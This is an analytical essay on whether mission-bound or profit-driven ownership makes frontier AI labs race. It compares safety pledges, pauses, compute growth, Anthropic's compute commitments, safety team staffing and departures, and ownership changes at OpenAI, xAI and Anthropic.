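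These objections are strong, and the extra measures would help with the first two. But neither company has offered to stop at a particular point while others continue. The Future of Life Institute made the same complaint about the labs' earlier calls for a pause, which Google DeepMind's chief executive also supported. Each proposed pause would have taken effect only if several companies in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

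Anthropic's share filing is equally cautious. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals without it. Kaplan wrote in December that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. The two positions are compatible only if oversight doesn't slow Anthropic so much that a less careful rival achieves it first.

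Common limits appeal to a lab whatever its owners want. If every competitor has to stop at the same point, waiting another week hardly lowers anyone's chance of being first, so a in the inequality falls to nearly zero and a lab gives up little by testing more. A lab whose owners care only about profit could sincerely support such a limit, especially if it is losing ground. The proposals are therefore weak evidence that a mission makes labs more restrained, even though the two mission-bound labs made them.

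### Does competition outweigh ownership?

Two mission-bound labs and two ordinary for-profit ones weakened their pledges within just over a year, judging by the dates of the two known changes and the review. This favors the capital account, in which competition pushes every lab in the same direction whoever owns it. The labs' own explanations also support it. One reviewer for the Institute blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks "across the board", but OpenAI had introduced its clause about rivals ten months earlier, so imitation of Anthropic can't be the whole explanation.

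This argument is incomplete, though, because labs can move in the same direction and still be far apart. If one lab's promises fall from 9 to 6 on some scale of strictness and another's fall from 5 to 2, competition has weakened both equally and the original difference remains. The Institute's grades for safety frameworks show such a difference. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The difference between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is small, and the reviewers' judgments are partly subjective, but the order is the one the profit account would predict.

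Those who think ownership matters can make a better argument from the pauses themselves. Every act of restraint in the table came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the record contains no comparable announcement by the other seven labs. OpenAI also stopped work twice without waiting for its competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no lab can slow down alone. Labs evidently can do so for a week or two, but they refuse to promise in advance to stop for as long as safety requires.

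The strength of this evidence depends on which labs had a reason to pause. If two of the nine labs had paused at random, the chance that both would be the mission-bound ones would be 1 in 36, or about 3%. But only a lab with a dangerously capable model can hold one back. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had such models, the chance would be 1 in 3, and the pattern would be unsurprising. OpenAI's pauses also followed its own security failures, so a lab with better containment would have had less reason to pause.

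A list of announced pauses also leaves out labs that quietly delay a model or keep it from their own staff until outside tests are finished, so the other seven labs may have held back more than the public record shows.

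## Compute growth and where the money comes from

A lab can pause training for two weeks and still end the year with several times as much computing power. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that same year that the company would spend $50 billion on compute, about three times its 2025 total. If profit-seeking owners cause labs to race, mission-bound labs should be adding compute more slowly than the others.

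### What "compute" can mean

News reports use the word "compute" for at least four quantities. The first is the compute used to train a single model, which depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The second is all the compute a lab has in operation on a given day. The third is what a lab spends on compute in a year, and the fourth is what it has promised to pay for capacity in future years.

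Meta used far fewer chips to train one model than its AI lab had or the company owned. In 2024 it trained Llama 3 405B, which took about twice as much compute as GPT-4, on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By the end of that year its AI lab had the equivalent of about 248,000 H100s, and Meta as a whole owned the equivalent of about 829,000. In October 2025 Meta signed $40 billion of cloud computing contracts, but probably little of that capacity was running by the end of the year.

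Compute in operation is a better measure for comparing labs than the compute used in a single training run, spending, or contracts. A single training run is a small part of what a lab does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training of models. Spending depends on prices, and Google probably pays less than half as much per unit of computing as a lab that rents Nvidia chips. Contracts are hard to compare because some can run for twenty years and others can end at three months' notice.

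### The mission-bound labs probably grew fastest in 2025

Epoch AI counts every chip in H100 equivalents, based on how many simple operations the chip can perform per second. The table gives Epoch's median estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 4.5 |
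| Meta | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 4.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 3.8 |
| xAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79) | 3.1 |

The profit account predicts the reverse order. This order is also uncertain, because the ranges overlap so much that Google DeepMind's compute could easily have grown faster than both OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

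Another problem with Anthropic's growth factor is that Epoch AI estimated the lab's 2024 compute from spending but its 2025 compute mainly from electrical power. The power figure came from a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI, its competitor, had given to its own investors. The choice of method affects the result. For OpenAI, Epoch AI used power in both years, and the growth factor fell from 4.5 to 3.2 when it tried spending instead. Anthropic's 2025 spending was only 42% of OpenAI's, but according to the memo it had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. The memo may still be roughly right, because two Amazon sites alone probably gave Anthropic the equivalent of 500,000 to 700,000 H100s, and it rented many other chips from Amazon and Google.

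Anthropic's spending also grew faster than OpenAI's, though by a smaller margin. OpenAI's reported cloud bill grew 2.4-fold, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, while Anthropic's grew 2.7-fold, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion. The gap widened in 2026. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the fourth quarter matches the third, Anthropic's total for the year will be about $29 billion, more than four times its 2025 bill. OpenAI's planned $50 billion is about three times its 2025 bill.

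So the evidence counts against the profit account, at least for these five labs. It does little to distinguish the capital account from the mission account, since both allow for steep growth at mission-bound labs. Anthropic also started from a low level, which makes a high growth factor easier to reach, but xAI started from almost the same level and grew more slowly.

### Where a lab's compute ends and its parent's begins

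The wide ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta exist because neither parent company publishes how it divides its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits Google with the equivalent of about five million H100s, a quarter of the world's total. About 3.4 million of them were probably up and running at the end of 2025. Google's finance chief has said that around half of its AI compute serves the cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs Google DeepMind's models for corporate customers. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind's work takes up 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, so its share of the whole is

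0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%.

That share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 67%. Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI only if the share was above about 51%, so identifying the lab with the most compute in the world requires a guess about Google's internal accounts.

Meta splits its chips between its AI lab and the recommendation systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI puts the lab's share at 33% to 81% and calls the estimate "pretty rough".

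Capital spending totals don't isolate what each lab spends on compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected total for the big cloud and data center companies at nearly $700 billion in 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) measured $156.1 billion in the first quarter alone. Those totals include chips for advertising systems, leases on buildings that aren't in use yet, and capacity for other labs. Some of Alphabet's money pays for chips that Anthropic rents, so adding Alphabet's capital spending to Anthropic's contracts counts those chips twice. Alphabet reports a narrower item, made up mostly of shared AI research, that rose from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.8 billion in 2025, but it also covers staff, legal costs and philanthropy.

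SpaceX's filing has a similar gap, because its AI segment combines xAI with the social network X. The filing reports that in 2025 depreciation on AI chips rose by $1.67 billion and infrastructure and cloud costs rose by about $1.85 billion. It doesn't give the 2024 level of those cloud costs, so readers can't use it to calculate a growth rate for xAI's spending.

Willison (2026) quotes the passage of the filing in which SpaceX discloses that Anthropic will pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for compute at Colossus and Colossus II, the data centers xAI set up before SpaceX acquired it. Google agreed to pay another $920 million a month from October 2026. By the middle of the year, SpaceX had the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, of which about 1.1 million were left for its own lab. An owner who cared only about xAI winning would be unlikely to rent a data center to one of its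 strongest rivals. xAI may not have been able to make good use of the chips, but the deal still shows that an owner's interest in profit can also take compute away from a lab.

Epoch AI's series covers only the largest American labs. DeepSeek's funding is much better documented than its compute, and outsiders can't work out how many chips it runs from the size of its two funding rounds. Z.ai is easier to study, and Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* separates its research compute from its staff costs. Outsiders can see far more of a lab's finances once it sells shares to the public, so the available data depend partly on the lab's ownership form, which is the variable being studied.

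### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's October filing is the best source on how a frontier lab pays for compute, but readers disagree widely on the total of its future commitments. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts the total at $441 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a range that starts at $542 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion for cloud computing and up to $750 billion with leased chips. Mowshowitz estimates roughly $800 billion.

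Anthropic then amended the filing on November 2 and gave its own total of $895.4 billion. The total depends on which commitments are counted. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds up the minimum payments to the largest suppliers. *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (AdValorem, 2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or cancellable. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) mentions estimated payments that Anthropic left out of the total.

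| What the total includes | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, due even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity | 276.2 |
| All commitments without conditions or a right to cancel | 681.6 |
| All commitments | 895.4 |
| All commitments plus the estimated payments outside the total | 1,045–1,070 |

The agreement with SpaceX is worth more than $40 billion if it runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is certain at any moment.

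By the amendment of November 10, Anthropic's compute commitments had reached $900.9 billion, more than 130 times what it spent on compute in 2025, but they stretch to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The second figure averages about $106 billion a year, less than three times the pace of the third quarter. Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling every year, so these contracts imply slower growth unless it signs many more, which Mowshowitz thinks it will have to do.

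Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as showing $141 billion raised and $131 billion on hand. About two thirds of the money raised came from two funding rounds, which Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, lists as $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May. Anthropic had so much left because its customers were paying for the compute. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly twice the compute bill, and cash flow was positive. The stock market listing in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

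OpenAI is harder to assess. It filed confidentially for its own listing in June 2026, according to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), so outsiders have to piece together its commitments from other companies' disclosures. CoreWeave, a cloud company, lists contracts with OpenAI worth $22 billion from 2025 alone.

### Why buying chips isn't the same as racing

Much of this growth follows customer demand. Around a billion people use OpenAI's products, and serving them took about half of its compute in 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, so it grew faster than the company's compute. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that demand for AI output across the industry is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing only three- to fourfold. A lab facing that shortage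 would buy every chip it could get even if it didn't care about being first to a new capability.

The total can also overstate how fast research is growing. If a lab's compute grows by a factor G while the share that goes to research changes from s₁ to s₂, its research compute grows by

G × s₂/s₁.

The share of OpenAI's compute used for research fell to about half in 2025. If it had been 60% the year before, 4.5-fold growth in total compute would mean only 3.75-fold growth in research compute. Research compute also includes safety experiments, and labs rarely disclose how much those use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how they divide compute among uses and that governments collect the figures confidentially. Until something like that happens, outsiders may be unable to tell a lab that doubles its safety research from one that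 doubles everything else.

Rivals influence these purchases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that a lab with too little capacity could lose customers to competitors, while one with too much might be unable to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans for growth near the pessimistic end of its forecasts, around the tenth percentile. Yet in the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5 billion of short-term compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the company's change from a quarterly profit to a loss to that purchase. The purchase looks hurried, but as far as anyone can tell, it only cost Anthropic money and did not reduce its safety margin.

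### Funding can be part of ownership's effect

Rich labs can do many things that poor ones can't, so holding funding constant when comparing labs makes sense if funding is a confounder. But if a lab has its money because of its ownership form, this control removes any effect that ownership has on racing through funding.

Suppose Lab A is a nonprofit that can accept only donations and raises $2 billion, while Lab B sells shares and raises $10 billion. Suppose also that each billion moves a lab closer to the frontier, where rivals are near, and so shortens its safety testing by half a week. Lab B's shareholders also push for early launches, which shortens its testing by another week regardless of its budget.

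| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab A with Lab B's funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding, in billions of dollars | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Weeks of testing lost because of funding | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Weeks of testing lost because of shareholders | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total weeks lost | 1 | 6 | 5 |

Lab B gives up five more weeks than Lab A. Holding funding constant means comparing Lab B with the last column, and the difference shrinks to one week. If Lab B could raise the extra $8 billion only because it sells shares, ownership really accounts for all five weeks, and the adjustment has thrown away four of them. If Lab B raised more because it had a better product, one week is the right answer. In general, when a share q of the funding gap comes from ownership, the full effect in this example is

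1 + 0.5 × 8 × q weeks,

or three weeks if ownership explains half the gap.

Which number to use depends on the question. Someone choosing a legal form for a new lab needs the full effect, because the form will determine how much the lab can raise. Someone asking what would happen if Lab B kept its money but lost its shareholders needs the one-week figure.

The value of q has probably changed over time. It was large for OpenAI in 2019, when the lab needed a for-profit arm to raise enough money. It is probably much smaller for comparisons between mission-bound and ordinary labs today, because both can sell shares. Investors evidently accepted the powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, since the company's listing was the largest in history, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

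Ownership still affects where the money comes from. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab can draw on their parents' advertising income, whereas Anthropic has to raise money from outsiders, some of which are its suppliers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb part of lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying, which makes its borrowing cheaper. Google is also Anthropic's shareholder, landlord, customer and competitor.

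Funding on these terms can pressure a company to hurry even if no shareholder asks it to. Anthropic owes about $1.4 billion a week over the year from October 2026, much of it whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can leave at short notice. The company wrote in its filing that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. The pressure is not yet severe, because older models would keep earning if a new one were delayed, and the cash from investors and the listing would cover about three years of payments at that rate. If revenue stalled, though, the directors would have to meet the same payments whether a trust or shareholders had chosen them.

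## Safety staff and the resources they were given

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Labs rarely say how much they will spend on safety, so this figure gave outsiders a specific commitment to check.

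Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never received close to 20%. The team got a much smaller amount through the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but managers routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. The six sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. However, Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

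The pledge was also vague. According to one source, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and most of the total in the last year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the pledge when it closed the team, although the closure made the pledge much harder to keep.

Even if OpenAI had fully kept its pledge, the pledge would have been worth less than it seemed, because a fifth of the compute secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and tripled its compute every year, reaching 2,700 units by July 2026. On the most generous reading, the pledge was for 20 units a year, which would be 0.7% of the 2026 total. Five units a year would be less than 0.2%.

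None of Kahn's sources blamed a rival for the missing compute. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI gave safety research less than it had promised, but not that competition was the reason.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until that April, estimated that about 16 of its staff still worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that there had previously been about 30. That is a large drop within months, but both figures come from one former employee. Kokotajlo also acknowledged that some former Superalignment staff had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

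More people left over the following months. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Miles Brundage, who led a team on how OpenAI and society should prepare for advanced AI, resigned in October 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI broke up another team, Mission Alignment. According to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), a critical blog post, the team had seven people, all of whom OpenAI reassigned. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

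That July, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left during a reorganization. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is Vice President of Research and Safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

David Robinson's resignation in October 2026 is the one most directly connected to racing. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes a related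 argument, that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. Robinson was in a good position to see how launches worked, but the complaint is about pace and culture, so we can't tell from it whether the safety teams had too few people or chips.

### What the labs disclose about their teams

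In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked labs to name their technical safety research teams, describe the teams' work, and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff. Only Z.ai gave a number. The next table shows the answers about teams and the answers to four other questions on safety practices.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
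| Which safety teams does the lab have? | Eight subteams and projects | Four teams "and more" | No answer | Two teams | One team |
| How many technical staff do they have? | Not given | Not given | No answer | Not given | "10+" |
| Is the safety framework in operation? | In progress | Mostly | Fully | Mostly | No published framework |
| Is there a plan for keeping AGI under control? | Yes, published | Yes, internal | No answer | Yes, published | Yes, internal |
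| Must the lab tell authorities if a model is too dangerous to release? | No written policy | No answer | It aims to share relevant information | No answer | Yes, the regulator |
| Which emergency measures are in place? | Rollback and response plans | Referred to its policies | No answer | No answer | All five on the list |

Without staff numbers, nobody can test the prediction that mission-bound labs devote a larger share of their staff to safety. The labs' other answers don't follow ownership. Of the four labs with a framework, Google DeepMind reported the most complete implementation and OpenAI the least. But a lab that promises little can easily do everything it promised, so these answers reflect the frameworks as much as the effort behind them. Z.ai claimed every emergency measure on the list, including a live drill, but the Institute's reviewers gave it a D− overall.

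Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai each said they had released the same version of their latest flagship model that they had put through final safety tests. OpenAI's answer to this question is unusable because the published table repeats Google DeepMind's text about Gemini in OpenAI's column.

In the survey, OpenAI also explained the missing fine-tuning tests that testers complained about in 2025. It said it had not fine-tuned GPT-5.5 on dangerous tasks but had tested a version without safety training, which it considers sufficient for a model whose weights it doesn't publish. It did fine-tune gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, on biology and hacking. So by 2026, OpenAI's policy was to leave out these tests for models whose weights it didn't publish. This is defensible because customers without the weights have fewer ways to retrain the model, but someone who stole the weights would not have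 that limitation.

According to the Institute's report, there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. xAI didn't answer the survey, so the lack of evidence may be partly a lack of disclosure. The company has published a safety framework and model cards, so someone there must have worked on them. Still, a lab with a substantial safety team would have good reasons to mention it.

Company filings give the total number of employees but not the number who work on safety. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its survey answer is compatible with 100 of them working on safety, which would be 1.9% of staff, or with 500, which would be 9.4%.

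### Four measures of safety resources

Researchers could compare labs by the number of safety staff, their share of all staff, their share of compute, or the number who leave. Even at a single lab, one of these measures can rise while another falls. The next table shows a hypothetical lab that doubles its safety team while the company as a whole triples in size.

| Measure | At the start | Two years later |
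|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 60 | 120 |
| All staff | 600 | 1,800 |
| Safety staff as a share of all staff | 10% | 6.7% |
| Compute for safety research, in units | 8 of 100 (8%) | 24 of 600 (4%) |
| Safety staff who left during the year | 6 (10% of the team) | 12 (10% of the team) |

If a lab doubles its safety team and triples the team's compute while its total staff triples and its total compute grows sixfold, safety's share of the staff falls by a third and its share of compute by half. The lab's claim of growth and a critic's claim of decline would both be true. A journalist counting resignations would find twice as many as before, even if each safety researcher was no more likely to leave. In general, if the safety staff grows by a factor g and the total staff by a factor h, safety's share of the staff is multiplied by g/h, which is 2/3 here.

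Headcount is the best guide to what a safety team can do, since a test that needs ten people needs them however large the sales department is. Safety's share of staff is a better guide to a lab's priorities, but only with the right denominator. If most of the 1,200 new employees sell software and the technical staff doubled from 300 to 600, safety's share of technical staff stayed at 20%, and the decline in its share of all staff reflects sales hiring rather than racing.

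Compute share is probably the most informative of the four measures and the hardest to obtain. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026 and nearly three times as much on compute and infrastructure. At a company like that, access to chips can limit a research team more than its salary budget does. For example, a shortage of compute blocked the more ambitious ideas of OpenAI's Superalignment team even while it still had about 25 people.

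AI agents make headcounts less meaningful. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether these tools speed up safety teams as much as other teams, and that safety research may be harder to accelerate because its results are harder to measure. Suppose a share s of researchers work on safety, and agents multiply their output by m and everyone else's by n. Safety's share of the total output is then

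s × m / (s × m + (1 − s) × n).

If a tenth of the researchers work on safety, and AI agents double those researchers' output but quadruple everyone else's, safety's share of the output falls from 10% to 5.3% even though staffing hasn't changed. Chan and colleagues also recommend that companies track researcher headcount, which they think outsiders could start estimating from public sources.

All four measures leave out money that a lab or its owner spends elsewhere. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. That is about 0.015% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health and to what it calls AI resilience, and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba moved to the Foundation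 to lead the resilience work, and his move would appear as a loss in a count of the company's own staff.

This spending on research outside the company comes from OpenAI's ownership form, because no other lab in the comparison belongs to a foundation with a public purpose. But it doesn't give OpenAI's own testers more time before a launch, so it is weak evidence about racing.

### Who counts as safety staff

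Kokotajlo counted only people who worked on the long-term risks of AGI. OpenAI also had staff who worked on the safety of its existing models, and including them would have made the total much larger and the percentage loss probably smaller. The Institute's survey similarly distinguishes immediate product safety, such as blocking harmful requests, from more fundamental research. Z.ai, the only lab that disclosed a number, describes its team's work as product safety, so it might have no safety staff by Kokotajlo's definition.

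The narrow definition has problems too. Goldman observes that some of the best methods for controlling today's models came from researchers who were worried about AGI. A sensible compromise is to report both a narrow and a broad figure. If a lab with 2,000 technical staff has 40 people in fundamental safety research and another 160 in product safety, its share is 2% by the narrow definition and 10% by the broad one. Comparing one lab's narrow figure with another's broad figure would therefore show a fivefold difference even if the two labs had identical staffing.

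Reorganizations such as OpenAI's in July 2026, which put safety and research under one executive, make safety staff even harder for outsiders to count because they are no longer a clearly separate team. The change may help safety researchers influence how a model is trained, instead of only examining it at the end. But it may also weaken them, since the executive they would ask to delay a model is now also responsible for research progress.

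### Why departures are hard to interpret

Until May 2024, OpenAI required people leaving the company to sign an agreement not to criticize it or acknowledge that the clause existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. According to Kahn, after Vox reported this, Sam Altman said that he had been unaware of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company would fix its exit paperwork. Public criticism from former staff after that date may partly reflect greater freedom to speak, so a yearly count of such criticism could be a misleading measure of changes in safety.

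The Future of Life Institute criticizes Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, so a quiet departure from Meta is less reassuring than one from a lab that lets former staff talk. A fall in the number of safety papers is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect less research or less permission to publish. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish work on AGI risks.

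Staff also leave for different reasons, which a simple count of departures does not show. CNN (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026 that OpenAI had fired the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed a plan to allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she called "absolutely false". The same week, the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over OpenAI's advertising plans. Later in the year, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. None of these cases is clearly about rushing to beat a rival.

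Anthropic loses safety staff as well. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying "the world is in peril". Another employee, Coxon, left in September, shortly before the company published its share filing, and said the resignation was "not a marketing stunt". The news site The State of AI calls the public resignation over safety "a recognized genre". Departures from one lab can also add staff to another, as when Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

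Mission-bound labs are likely to do badly on a measure of safety staff departures even if they treat safety well, for the same reasons that they get more bad press about testing. A lab without a safety team will have no departures from one to count. Departures are therefore most useful as a source of specific, checkable claims, such as Leike's about compute, rather than as a score.

### Ownership or founders?

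Even if Anthropic published its numbers and had the largest safety share of any lab, that wouldn't show that its Long-Term Benefit Trust or public benefit status was responsible. Founders are a general confounder in such comparisons, and Anthropic's founders both wanted a lab that did a lot of safety research and chose its legal form. They came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei was vice president of research and Daniela Amodei was vice president of safety and policy, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research service. Another co-founder, Christopher Olah, leads Anthropic's research on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The founders might have hired the same people at an ordinary company.

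OpenAI's safety resources, like its testing time, changed while its ownership form stayed the same, so it offers a partial test of whether ownership form determines them. Kahn's sources said Sutskever, a co-founder, was the only member of Superalignment with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five sources said the team's problems getting compute then became worse, although another said they had existed from the start. If the five are right, Sutskever's standing affected the team's access to compute more than the nonprofit's legal control did.

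Defenders of ownership can reasonably reply that the nonprofit's board lost several members in the same crisis, including directors focused on AGI safety, so the owner's powers stayed the same but different people exercised them. On this view, ownership matters when the controlling body contains people willing to use its powers. That is plausible, but it makes the choice of directors at least as important as the legal form, and founders usually have a great deal of influence over that choice in a young company.

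Anthropic could eventually provide a better test. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to take over once they leave. If the share of staff and compute devoted to safety didn't fall after that, the legal structure would be a large part of the reason. Researchers would need figures from before the change, which Anthropic doesn't yet publish.

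## What happened when labs changed owners or legal form

Anthropic and Meta differ in their founders, products and history as well as in who elects their directors, so it is hard to attribute differences in their behavior to ownership. Comparing one lab before and after a change of ownership or legal form avoids part of this problem, because its staff, models and competitors are nearly the same just after the change. If the lab soon starts behaving differently, the change is a plausible cause, provided that nothing else important happened at about the same time.

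OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all gone through such changes.

| Event | Date | Who controls the lab | Who has a claim on the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sets up a capped-profit company | March 2019 | The nonprofit, as before | Investors and staff up to a cap, the nonprofit above it |
| xAI drops its benefit-corporation status | May 2024 | Musk, as before | No change |
| OpenAI's recapitalization | October 28, 2025 | The nonprofit, as before, though with a narrower safety mandate | All holders of ordinary stock, without caps |
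| xAI joins SpaceX, which then lists its shares | February and June 2026 | Musk, as before | SpaceX's shareholders, including the public since June |
| Anthropic lists its shares | November 19, 2026 | The Trust still elects most directors; the founders gain a majority of other shareholder votes | Existing holders and the public |

None of these events put new people in control of a lab, which would have been the clearest test of whether ownership affects racing. xAI lost only a legal label in 2024, and OpenAI mainly changed who could profit. Anthropic's listing shifted formal voting power, but toward the people already running the company.

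### The profit cap of 2019

OpenAI had been a pure nonprofit until it created a company that could take outside investment. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit was to receive everything above that. The nonprofit kept control of the company. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company at any one time, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

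Under the cap, an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. The cap would make no difference to a stake worth $400 million, but if the stake were worth $3 billion, the nonprofit would get $2 billion of it. A cap this high weakens investors' reasons to hurry only if the company becomes extraordinarily valuable. OpenAI negotiated later investors' caps individually, and the Future of Life Institute notes that their size was not transparent.

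OpenAI's 2019 change is a poor test of whether giving investors a claim on profits causes racing. ARK's release data start in 2023, so they don't cover it. Far fewer labs were close behind OpenAI in 2019, so it had less reason to cut testing time, whoever owned it. OpenAI also made the change to raise money, so any later change in its behavior might have come from the money rather than the new investors' wishes.

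### What changed at OpenAI in October 2025

OpenAI's original plan for its 2025 restructuring would have been a much better experiment. In December 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company and give the nonprofit shares in return. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, were reviewing the plan. OpenAI dropped the transfer of control in May 2025, after what the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. Outside critics had also campaigned against the transfer.

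The final terms leave the Foundation with Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors. In a memorandum signed with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) lists decisions that also need the Foundation's written approval, such as changing the company's mission, selling most of its assets or giving other shareholders a vote on directors. The Foundation's board can give up its Class N shares. It must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to weaken the rights attached to them.

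Two of the terms bear most directly on racing. Directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions, and the safety committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum describes the committee's right of approval as "consistent with current practice", so on this point the attorneys general mostly protected an existing power.

The mission lost influence over decisions outside safety. Not For Private Gain calls safety decisions "the narrow domain in which total nonprofit control survived", and points out that OpenAI hasn't published how it defines them. The definition would matter if, for example, the directors had to choose between launching a model now and launching it after three more weeks of tests. They could consider the revenue lost by waiting if the choice counted as a product decision, but not if it counted as a safety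 decision.

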